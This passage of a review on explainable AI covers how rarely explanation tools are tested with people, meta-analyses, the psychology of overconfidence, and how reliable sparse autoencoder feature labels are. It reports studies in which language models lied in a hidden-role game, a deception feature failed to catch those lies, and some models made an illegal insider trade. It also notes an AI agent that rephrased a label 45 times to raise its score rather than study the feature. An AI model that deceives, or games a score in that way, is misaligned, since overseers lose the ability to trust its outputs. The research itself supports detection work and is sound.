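Experiments with the intended users would avoid much of this guesswork, but they are rare. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports a search of a large database that found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts suggesting human evaluation. The team read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations on people.

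The true figure is probably higher, because the search used phrases such as "user test" and "human evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for this kind of research. For example, the abstract of the paper by Bansal and colleagues includes "user studies" but none of the required phrases. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the figure to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five had evaluated their methods with users. By either figure, most explanation tools are published without any test of whether people understand them.

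Many of the 128 studies were weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, many used college students instead of the intended users, and several had only two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether they thought something was explainable. As the meal experiment showed, people's answers to such questions may not predict what they will do.

The fraud-review experiment provides much more direct evidence about experts, because professional reviewers took part. Explanations added little accuracy once the reviewers could see the model's score, as in the crowdworker experiments and the trial of heatmaps with hospital clinicians.

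The finding that explanations increase acceptance of wrong outputs has less support in studies of experts. With heatmaps, the factory workers accepted fewer wrong outputs and the radiologists accepted more, though the radiologists' increase could have been due to chance. The crowdworker experiments make increased overreliance a serious possibility for experts, but they can't show how common or large it is.

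### What the meta-analyses find

The average effect in a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments, depends heavily on which conditions are compared. *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a meta-analysis of 44 studies from nine papers. People did better with an AI and its explanations than alone, but no better than people who had the AI's output without explanations.

Haag (2025), in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, reached a similar conclusion. AI support with explanations improved performance on classification tasks, but the explanations were not the main reason. The type of explanation made little difference, while the measured effect varied with the studies' risk of bias. A larger analysis, Haag (2026), *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, covers 4,589 participants. It compares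 AI support with explanations to unaided decisions, so the effect it attributes to explanations includes any benefit from the AI's answer.

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used a higher standard, comparing people working with an AI to either the people or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. On average, people working with an AI did worse, and explanations did not change that. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated meta-analysis that updates as new experiments appear, uses the same statistical model, which accounts for the relatedness of results from the same experiment.

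Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and argued that its average was too pessimistic. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice, and didn't tell participants the right answers. When people working with the AI had explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

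This is encouraging for experts who learn how their cases turn out, but it doesn't show that explanations caused the improvement. In the beer-review experiment, people who got feedback and explanations outperformed both the AI and unaided people, which counts as a success by this measure, but people who got feedback and only the AI's confidence did just as well. The comparison is also between studies that varied in many other ways. Berger and colleagues found that none of the 74 had randomly assigned which participants got feedback.

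## Psychological causes of the added confidence

People find out that they have misunderstood a model when they learn the right answers. Without that feedback, an explanation can raise their confidence without improving their accuracy, as happened with the fraud reviewers. Psychologists and computer scientists have proposed at least five causes, which lead to different predictions.

| Proposed cause | Why confidence would rise | What it predicts |
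|---|---|---|
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Readers mistake a partial grasp of the model for a full one | Confidence falls when readers have to explain the model themselves |
| Mere presence | Readers respond to being given a reason, whatever it is | An empty explanation works about as well as a real one |
| Technical detail | Numbers and jargon feel like insight | Irrelevant detail raises confidence, mostly among non-experts |
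| Confirmation | Readers look for the features they expect and then stop | Expected features raise confidence and unexpected ones lower it |
| Authority and popularity | Readers assume that other people have checked the tool | The same plot earns more trust under a famous name |

Several of these could affect the same reader at once.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people think they understand everyday devices better than they do. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of these things, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.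 When they rated their understanding again, they gave lower ratings.

Someone who has used thousands of zippers might rate their understanding of them at 5. When asked how the slider locks the teeth together, they get stuck after two sentences and lower the rating to 3. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overrated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals. This is probably because people notice at once when they don't know a capital, but almost anyone can say something about a zipper without knowing how it works.

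It is well established that people rate their understanding of a device lower after trying to explain how it works. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found this again in three preregistered studies with 607 people. The reason is less clear. The usual account is that people discover gaps in what they know about the device. But *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports that explaining something unrelated also lowers the ratings, so people may be losing confidence more generally.

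In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on explanation tools. They suspected that people who know which features a model uses, and have seen their effects in a few cases, come to believe they know how the model works in every case. SHAP values make this mistake easy because they hide how features interact.

Participants played private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of default risk and coloured shading that showed the SHAP value of each feature. The researchers guided 40 people through the study by video call, and another 107 did it alone online. Most had no practical experience of AI. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at each stage.

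| Average rating of own understanding | Guided (40) | Online (107) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the SHAP display | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation of the model | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test on the model's predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, such as which of five risk bands the model would assign to a new request. The guided group got 2.85 right on average and the online group 2.66, compared with about 1.9 expected from guessing.

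The guided group's ratings dropped when they tried to write an explanation, much as Rozenblit and Keil would predict. The online group's ratings hardly changed until they saw their scores. People who are overconfident for any reason might lower their ratings after getting two thirds of a test wrong, so the online result shows overconfidence but gives little evidence of its cause. The online participants had spent less than half as long exploring the display as the guided group, and may not have tried hard enough to notice what they couldn't explain.

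It is also unclear how much of the overconfidence came from the SHAP values. The online group rated their understanding at 4.33 before they had seen any. On the researchers' scale, a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features, which is a high rating for people who had seen only a table of predictions. Ratings rose by only 0.42 points after they saw the SHAP values, and some of that increase could have come from the extra time. Everyone had seen SHAP values before taking the test, so the study shows that people overrate their understanding after using the tool, but not that the tool made them overrate it more.

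Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people SHAP plots, heatmaps and other displays with and without a written explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26, with the largest increases among people with the least experience of explanation tools. The team did not test whether anyone understood the displays better. A statistical analysis suggested that people trusted the model more partly because they felt they understood it, though the design can't establish that this feeling caused the added trust.

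In the conference poster *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov (2025) reported that using ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of explanatory depth. The finding concerned people's ability to explain phenomena in general, not their understanding of a model.

### Explanations with no content

The idea that people will accept any reason comes from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let her go first. When she had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed to a plain request, 94% agreed when she said she was in a rush, and 93% agreed when she said she had to make copies. The last reason didn't explain why she should go first, since everyone at the machine had to make copies.

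*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested how empty explanations affect trust, using a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as a message that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm, and ten saw real ones, which included calorie needs and the system's level of certainty.

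| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the salad (of 10) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Felt they understood how the app processed the data (of 10) | 2 | 8 | 6 |

Eight people felt they understood a process that nobody had described to them. But the groups were tiny, and a difference of four people to none could be chance. One of the supposedly empty explanations also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. All four people who chose salad in that group said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise.

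Larger studies suggest that the mere presence of an explanation does not fully account for the added confidence. When Kaur and colleagues rearranged the feature names in data scientists' plots in 2020, the data scientists became less confident in the model. This would not have happened if any plot were enough to produce the same confidence. In Spillner and colleagues' Eurovision experiment, slightly fewer people followed the AI when its advice came with invented reasons. The mere presence of plots could still have influenced the data scientists' willingness to deploy the model, which did not detectably change.

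Eiband and colleagues recommend using empty explanations as a control condition, as drug trials use placebos. Warren and colleagues included a similar control in their fact-checking experiment, and the real explanations did not detectably change how often people used the AI's verdicts.

### Irrelevant technical detail

*The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg et al., 2008) tested whether irrelevant brain science makes a bad explanation more satisfying. One of its 18 examples was the "curse of knowledge", the tendency to overestimate how many other people know a fact that you know. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking another person's point of view, while the bad one just repeated that people misjudge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the effect to circuitry in the frontal lobe, which adds nothing to either explanation.

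Adding neuroscience to bad explanations raised their ratings among 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students, but not among 48 experts. The experts found good explanations less satisfying when neuroscience was added.

The effect has replicated fairly well. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*, cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments that found a mild but reliable effect among lay people. In their own preregistered study of 430 people, the neuroscience again raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise. A related claim, that pictures of brains persuade people, has replicated much less well. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* lists two reviews and several other studies that failed to replicate it. Because heatmaps look a lot like brain scans, these failures give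 some reason to doubt that colourful overlays persuade people by their appearance alone.

All of this research tested whether people liked an explanation of human behaviour, not whether they trusted a model. The nearest equivalent for AI is a case study in *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), in which people saw an AI agent's actions explained either in words or in bare numbers. People with and without a background in AI both placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. Those with a background in AI associated numbers with logical, algorithmic thinking, even when they didn't fully understand them. Those without one took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

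Unlike the case study, which measured perceptions, the 2026 bar-exam experiment by Correll and colleagues measured behaviour. Participants followed more wrong predictions when the screen also showed accurate but irrelevant charts. This is probably the best evidence that technical detail increases overreliance, though the participants were not experts.

### Looking for the expected features

Readers usually have some idea of which features a sensible model would use. According to the confirmation account, they check whether those features appear in the explanation and, if so, look no further. This account overlaps with satisficing, because a match with expectations is one way to decide that an answer is good enough.

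Experiments outside AI support the first part. *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* (Scurich and Shniderman, 2014) reports two experiments in which people read a newspaper article about a neuroscience study. They judged the same study sound when its result agreed with what they already believed and poor when it did not.

Data scientists did something similar in the 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues. One respondent with genuine SHAP plots saw that the model gave widowed people a higher chance of a high income and called this correct, reasoning that widowed people are more likely to inherit assets. Respondents who found the explanations reasonable gave the model higher deployment ratings, even after the researchers accounted for experience and for how accurately people read the plots.

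Rearranging the feature names is a better test because confirmation and mere presence predict different results. If confirmation raises confidence, people should doubt a model when unexpected features top the list, and they did. They should also doubt a sound model that works in an unfamiliar way. Some of the six think-aloud participants in Chromik and colleagues' study assumed that the effect of a feature such as the number of dependents would run steadily in one direction, and called the AI illogical when it didn't.

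The bail study is the clearest case, although the law students seem to have looked more for reasons to reject the model than for confirmation that it was sensible. They reacted much more to race and gender than to the features they approved of.

There is much less evidence that readers stop looking once they find what they expect. Testing this would require recording what they look at after seeing expected features and comparing it with what they look at after seeing unexpected ones.

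### Trust in a well-known tool

The SHAP user who said all was good with the age spike also told Kaur and colleagues that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Another admitted not fully understanding SHAP values, but reasoned that the tool was popular and that its makers must have had a reason for showing them. A GAM user trusted the plots more because no other tool they had used offered anything similar.

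A few of the 11 people made these remarks. Practitioners in the study by Krishna and colleagues also often chose between methods based on the methods' reputation in the field. Neither team varied a tool's reputation, so we know that people give popularity as a reason, but not how much it affects their judgment. Researchers could easily test this directly by showing two groups the same plot, with a famous tool's name on it for one group and an unfamiliar name for the other.

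Users can reasonably place some trust in popular software, because thousands of people are likely to find bugs in it. Popularity doesn't protect against faults in the data or in the user's own interpretation.

### The argument about science done with AI

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett extended these ideas to whole research fields in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024). They start from the observation that people depend on what others know and easily mistake access to that knowledge for understanding of their own. They argue that AI tools encourage this mistake because scientists see the tools as more objective and more capable than human colleagues.

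They describe three illusions. Suppose a laboratory uses a model to predict which molecules will bind to a protein.

- The researchers may think they understand binding because they can predict it. This is the illusion of explanatory depth.
- They may think they are exploring every promising hypothesis when they are exploring only those the model can test, which Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth.
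- They may treat the model as having no point of view, although its training data reflect earlier scientists' choices. This is an illusion of objectivity.

If many laboratories use the same tools, Messeri and Crockett warn, a field could produce more results while understanding less.

Messeri and Crockett's argument draws on experimental work, including the research on explanatory depth, but they did not compare scientists who used AI with scientists who didn't. The step from individual scientists to whole fields is the hardest to test. A scientist who overrates their own understanding may still have colleagues who notice the gap, unless they all rely on the same model.

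Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in the essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, argue that accurate prediction creates an illusion of understanding even among the people who build a model. They cite Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most likely, but whose verbal explanation would have given wrong answers to slightly different versions of the problem. Heck (2026), in the essay *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, is more optimistic and argues that scientists can expose such illusions by registering predictions in advance and stating their theories as formal models.

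### Matching causes to cases

The GAM user's acceptance of the age spike fits authority better than confirmation of existing beliefs, because the user could not explain the spike and deferred to the plot. In the bail study, the students' own views about race and gender explain the result well without reference to the tool's reputation or the appeal of technical detail.

The illusion of explanatory depth plausibly explains the confidence of survey respondents who could not describe a plot's axis. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people often confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work, and someone who can pick out the longest bar in a SHAP plot could make the same mistake. But respondents who read the plots more accurately were also more confident, so the illusion does not explain all of the confidence.

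In other cases, the possible causes would produce the same result. Ratings in the study by Truss and colleagues would rise whether the text gave readers an illusion of depth, impressed them with detail or merely gave them a reason. The team did not measure actual understanding, so the text may also have improved it. A third condition with equally fluent but empty text, followed by a test of understanding, would separate some of these possibilities. Similarly, people in the bar-exam experiment may have responded to the technical content of the irrelevant charts or just to having more on the screen.

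The fraud reviewers' added confidence is also hard to attribute to one cause. If confirmation were the cause, their confidence should have risen most when the chart agreed with their own view of the case, but an average increase can't show whether it did.

### What expertise changes

Experts seem less easily swayed by irrelevant detail, at least in their own subject. In the study by Väth and colleagues, experts rated bad explanations lower when the explanations included neuroscience. But they were not clearly better than other people at telling good explanations from bad ones, and some gave high ratings to explanations that only restated the result.

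Expertise may also protect people only within their own field. The people with a background in AI who trusted bare numbers knew a lot about algorithms but didn't know what those numbers meant. A radiologist looking at SHAP values, or a data scientist looking at hospital records, is an expert in only part of what the explanation shows.

Experts have the illusion of explanatory depth too. Väth and colleagues cite research showing that experts tend to overestimate their knowledge of their own specialty. Confirmation could even be stronger among experts, because they have more definite ideas about what a model should use. None of the experiments with explanation tools tested this directly.

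Experience with machine learning made respondents to the 2020 survey more cautious on average, but not in every case. One respondent with four years of experience saw the rearranged plots and reported no red flags. Another, with two months of experience, worried that the spike in the late thirties described a specific group of people who would soon grow older.

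## Sparse autoencoder features and their labels

The data scientists in the earlier experiments read plots of familiar quantities such as age and education. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of unnamed features, and a language model usually writes the label for each one. A safety researcher looking for signs of dishonesty may be reassured to find a feature labelled "deception", much as some data scientists were reassured when a plot made sense to them. How much the researcher should trust the label depends on how the software produced it.

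### From activity to labelled features

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. Individual entries in the list are hard to interpret because they tend to be active in many unrelated contexts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites the list as a combination of many more features, typically with fewer than 1% of them active on any input. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied an SAE that turns 3,584 numbers from Google's open model Gemma 2 9B into 16,384 features.

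An encoder turns the activity x into a list of feature strengths z. A decoder then multiplies each strength by that feature's direction and adds the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard quantity that training tries to make small, averaged over many inputs:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. In the second, ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes it. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Other versions limit the number of active features directly by keeping only the strongest few.

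If λ is 0.1, two features with strengths 3 and 4 that reconstruct the activity perfectly give a loss of 0 + 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. One feature with strength 5 that leaves a squared error of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.6. Training therefore favours the single feature, even though its reconstruction is slightly worse. The formula doesn't measure whether a feature matches a human concept. Researchers hope that features will match concepts anyway, because a short text usually involves only a few concepts.

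Software labels the features afterwards. It runs a large collection of text through the model, picks out the passages on which a feature is most active, and asks a language model what they have in common. Another language model then scores the label by using it to predict where the feature is active. In a detection test, it judges whether a whole passage activates the feature, and in a fuzzing test, whether the highlighted words are the ones that activate it.

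SAE features seem easier to interpret than the model's neurons. For *Scaling Monosemanticity* (first published in 2024; current edition 2026), researchers inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons were typically active in several unrelated contexts and appeared much less interpretable than the features, and automated scoring gave the same result. This comparison supports using features instead of neurons, but it doesn't show how often a particular label is right.

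### A feature labelled "deception"

A hypothetical feature's top ten texts are all deceptive, such as forged invoices and false alibis, so the label "deception" fits them all. A researcher then tests the feature on 100 deceptive texts and 100 honest ones.

| | Feature active | Feature silent |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive texts | 30 | 70 |
| Honest texts | 20 | 80 |

The 70 deceptive texts that the feature missed could not appear in its top ten, because the list includes only texts that activate the feature. The 20 honest texts activated it more weakly than the top ten did, so they rank lower. A feature that activated on all 100 deceptive texts and no honest ones could have the same top ten.

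Used as a lie detector, this feature classifies 110 of the 200 texts correctly, or 55%. Of the 150 texts that do not activate it, 70 (47%) are deceptive, so inactivity is weak evidence of honesty. Activation also means little when deception is rare. If one text in 100 is deceptive, 10,000 texts include 100 deceptive ones and 9,900 honest ones. The feature would flag 30 of the deceptive texts and 1,980 of the honest ones, so only 1.5% of the flagged texts would be deceptive.

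*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes human studies of neuron descriptions for showing raters only the most strongly activating inputs. Those raters can't tell whether a description fits weaker activations, or whether every input that fits it activates the neuron.

Showing weaker activations solves only part of the problem. Korznikov and colleagues scored labels on 50 passages that activated the feature at varying strengths and 50 random passages that did not. A test like this would probably include some of the honest texts that activate the "deception" feature. But if one text in 100 is deceptive, the 50 passages that don't activate the feature will contain fewer than one deceptive passage on average, so the test would rarely reveal that some deceptive texts fail to activate it.

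*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models in a game that a player with a secret role could win by lying about it. All 38 lied at least once. In a Gemma model, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were inactive during most of the lies the team examined. Of the features expected to activate, only one, with a label about secrecy, did so reliably. In Llama 3.3 70B, adjusting more than 100 deception-related features did not stop the lies, although turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas.

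DeLeeuw and colleagues call these findings preliminary, and some models played only two games. The labels may also be accurate in a narrower sense than a safety researcher needs, since a feature can be active on passages about betrayal but not when the model itself lies.

In a separate test on insider trading, the team ignored the labels and looked at overall patterns of feature activity, which did distinguish prompts where the model made the illegal trade from prompts where it refused. So feature activity can contain information that a label search would miss, though researchers may not need an SAE to get it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) found no clear gain from SAE features over raw activity in detecting deception by Gemma 2 27B.

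### Testing what a feature misses

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) devised a way to look for missed texts without relying on a label. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked for ten new ones like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

Most of the 2,061 features the team tested did well. Of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9, 82 (6%) were active on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 (2%) on a fifth or fewer. The paper says "many" interpretable features have poor sensitivity, which overstates 6%. But the team had excluded about four fifths of the features it sampled, mostly because they were rare or stopped activating when the software shortened their passages, so the figure could be different for a full set.

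The new passages were good imitations of the features' real examples, so the features had missed text they should have activated on. People compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a feature with passages that did activate it, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79% of the failures indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of the genuine activating passages.

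Feature absorption is one known reason that a feature fails to activate on text that fits its label. A mathematics feature may not activate on algebra because a more specific algebra feature activates instead, which reduces the penalty for active features. Sensitivity also fell on average as SAEs got larger.

The "deception" feature could still pass this test. If its top texts were all about forged invoices, the new passages would also be about forged invoices, and the feature might be active on every one. It would then respond reliably to invoice fraud, but its label would be far too broad. Detecting this problem requires testing the feature on many kinds of deception.

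### High scores for random networks

A high label score also doesn't show that the model has learned the concept. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on language models of several sizes with SAEs trained on versions of the same models with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues had applied the same test to heatmaps in 2018. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the label scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only in a control condition that replaced each occurrence of a word with new random noise.

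Random networks can have features with accurate labels because the same word always enters the network as the same numbers. For example, a feature may be active whenever the word "Tuesday" appears. The label "the word Tuesday" will predict that activity very well, but it describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

The gap in label scores between trained and random models was larger for small models. In trained models, features in later layers depended less on single words, while features of random models stayed tied to one word or a few. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how abstract features are and always including a random model for comparison.

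Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In their most successful version, each feature's direction started at a random value and had to stay close to it. They compared this version with ordinary SAEs on four standard tests.

| Test (higher is better) | Ordinary SAE | Directions kept near random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model's activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
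| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognizing a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Directions that stayed "near random" could still change considerably during training. The rule allowed up to 36% of a direction's squared length to differ from its random starting point, and the encoder could learn freely. Versions with completely fixed random parts often did worse, for example scoring about 0.6 on reconstruction. The results show that passing these tests doesn't prove an SAE has found the model's real features, but they don't show that training adds nothing. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the tests, not SAEs as such.

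They also built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reconstructed the data about equally well. Nearly all the recovered features were common. This suggests that SAEs are likely to miss rare behaviours, though artificial data may not resemble a real model's activity.

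### How many labels fail

Two teams have checked automatic labels by hand, and both found many failures. In a project for the autumn 2025 round of SPAR, an AI safety research programme, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined the first 50 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B. They rejected a label if it failed any of five criteria, including accuracy, clear limits and brevity. Nineteen labels (38%) failed:

- seven were too broad or too narrow,
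- seven described the input when the feature was really about what the model would write next,
- three were unclear or too long, and
- two were factually wrong.

Not counting the three that were only hard to read as failures, the failure rate would be 32%. With 50 features, the true rate could plausibly be from about 25% to 53%, even if the first 50 are typical of the rest.

Kim and colleagues had three experts each spend about two hours sorting features with a tool that showed activating passages, labels from three language models, and scores. The experts judged between 85 and 106 features by hand, and software extended their judgments to all 16,384. By this method, 45% to 51% of features had good labels. Most of the others had no coherent pattern to describe, so a better label would not have helped.

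These percentages are rough, because the software's judgments matched a reference set, which one of the researchers had made with help from a language model, much less closely than the experts' did. On the same set, a rule that used only the automatic scores accepted 58% of the incoherent features as well explained. In their sessions, the experts caught 67% to 87% of the incoherent features but recognized fewer of the well-explained ones than the rule did. The rule's cut-off of 0.35 was lenient, since guessing should score about 0.5, so a stricter rule might have done better.

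Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *SAEVerbalizer* that the labels on Neuronpedia, a website where researchers browse SAE features, vary substantially in reliability. Before training a model on these labels to write new ones, they used a language model to filter out labels that were too vague or that the activating passages did not support. The filter was automatic, so it could have let through some bad labels, as the score-only rule did.

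Even an accurate label may apply to more than one feature. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) re-analysed 722 features that experts had labelled by hand and found that 82.1% shared their label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features, so someone who reads that a model used its plural-noun feature doesn't know which of the 101 it was. Standard scores don't penalize shared labels, because they test a label against one feature at a time. The share of features with shared labels is probably higher in this collection than in SAEs in general, since nearly all of its most common labels concern grammatical number or gender. McCann expects automatic labels to overlap at least as much, but did not test them.

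### Experts' labels that scored below automatic ones

Parkhamchuk and Payne also built an AI agent that could test its own hypotheses about a feature, and they asked human interpretability researchers to write labels using similar tools. They scored all the labels for 27 features.

| Average score | Human experts | AI agent | Standard automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 58.0% | 80.9% | 85.1% |
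| Fuzzing | 58.9% | 76.5% | 78.8% |
| Embedding similarity | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| All three | 67.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

In the paper's summary, the experts score 58% and the automated methods 82% and 84%, but the experts' figure is their detection score, while the other two are overall averages. The experts' label scored highest for only one of the 27 features.

The scoring method is clearly partly responsible for the experts' low scores. For one feature, the automatic label was just the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5% on detection. The experts' label also covered "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59%. For another, the experts wrote that the feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%, against 85.5% for one that described the input. Detection only measures how well a label identifies the passages that activate a feature, which puts a label about the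 feature's effect on the output at a disadvantage even if it is accurate.

The embedding scores suggest the same thing. They compare the label with the passages numerically, without a language model as judge, and on this measure the experts were less than two points behind. The judge may have had trouble applying long, qualified labels. But embedding similarity barely separated the three methods, so it may just be too insensitive to detect differences between them.

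*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) provides outside evidence on the scores. Paulo and Belrose looked at five passages at a time, four of which activated a feature, and tried to pick out the fifth. Across 105 features, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Their results correlated at 0.77 with fuzzing scores but only 0.48 with detection scores, so detection is a weak guide to whether people can see a feature's pattern. Yet the experts' labels did badly on fuzzing too, so the weakness of detection can't fully explain their poor scores.

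The experts' labels may also be flawed. Parkhamchuk and Payne consider them better because they meet the five criteria, but they chose those criteria themselves and the experts wrote to satisfy them. One of the main purposes of a label is to let readers predict a feature's activity, and a label that doesn't do this is inadequate even if everything in it is true. Asking people to predict activity on new passages using each set of labels would help show which set is better.

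Parkhamchuk and Payne suspect that the features themselves limit how good any label can be. They report that a feature's top passages often look clean, while the weaker activations, which make up more than 98% of the total, look much noisier. Paulo and Belrose found a milder version of this: people were right 78% of the time on the strongest activations and less often on weaker ones, though still well above chance. An accurate label for a messy feature has to be messy too, but neat labels score better. The AI agent learned this, and tried rephrasing one feature's label 45 times to gain 2% on the score, without investigating the feature any further.

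### Discovering concepts and acting on them

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that many of the disappointing results come from using SAEs for tasks that don't suit them. When researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler methods tend to work better. In a comparison across 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player, SAE features added no predictive power beyond the model's raw activity. This is expected because an SAE's reconstruction loses some of the information in the original activity.

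On this view, SAEs have an advantage when nobody knows the concept in advance. For example, researchers have used them to list concepts that predict which news headlines attract readers. An auditor could similarly use SAEs to look for unexpected concepts that bias a model's outputs. The reviewer who never suspected the watermark in the horse photographs needed such a list.

Bad labels do less damage in this role as long as someone tests every candidate separately, because a wrong label then wastes only an afternoon. But researchers can't treat the list as complete, because SAEs may miss rare concepts, as they did in the artificial data. Peng and colleagues also drew their distinction after the results were known, and one of the negative studies fits it poorly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that SAEs at first looked promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality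 data, both of which resemble discovery, but that simple methods did about as well.

Steering is the clearest case of acting on a known concept. Researchers add a feature's direction to a model's activity while it writes. Strengthening a feature for cake, for example, should make the model write about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared the SAEs' label scores with how well their features steered the models. A language model judged whether the steered text included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

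The rank correlation between the SAEs' label scores and their steering performance was 0.298 (95% interval 0.16 to 0.42). In a random pair of these SAEs, the one with better label scores is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. When the team selected features that strongly changed the model's predictions, steering improved considerably, but the link with label scores disappeared. These comparisons are between whole SAEs, so they don't show how well a particular feature's label predicts its effect, though they give researchers reason to test that directly.

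### Confidence in feature labels

All this evidence concerns the features and labels, but a misleading label harms only readers who trust it. No published experiment appears to have measured whether people's confidence in SAE labels matches the labels' accuracy, for example whether labels that readers are 90% sure of are right about 90% of the time.

The odd-one-out test by Paulo and Belrose measured how well people recognize a feature's pattern, but it deliberately used no labels. User studies of tools for exploring features had different aims. *ConceptViz* (2025) evaluated the effectiveness and usability of one such tool with twelve computer science students. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), participants explored a news classifier's features in open-ended two-hour sessions.

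In Kim and colleagues' study, one of the three experts read a summary of the automatic labels before looking at the passages, which made the expert too sceptical of the labels. For one feature, the summary was the word "missing". The expert searched the passages for that idea, found few matches and rejected the labels, but accepted them after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other judgments in this way. The two experts who studied the passages first showed no such effect. Researchers therefore can't assume that labels always make readers overconfident.

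## Attribution graphs and audits of models with planted flaws

An attribution graph combines many labelled features to explain one output, so a wrong label can distort the whole explanation. Building the graph involves further choices and omissions.

Anthropic researchers set out the attribution graph method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explained and tested it, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Two months later, Anthropic released software that lets anyone draw these graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

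### How researchers build a graph

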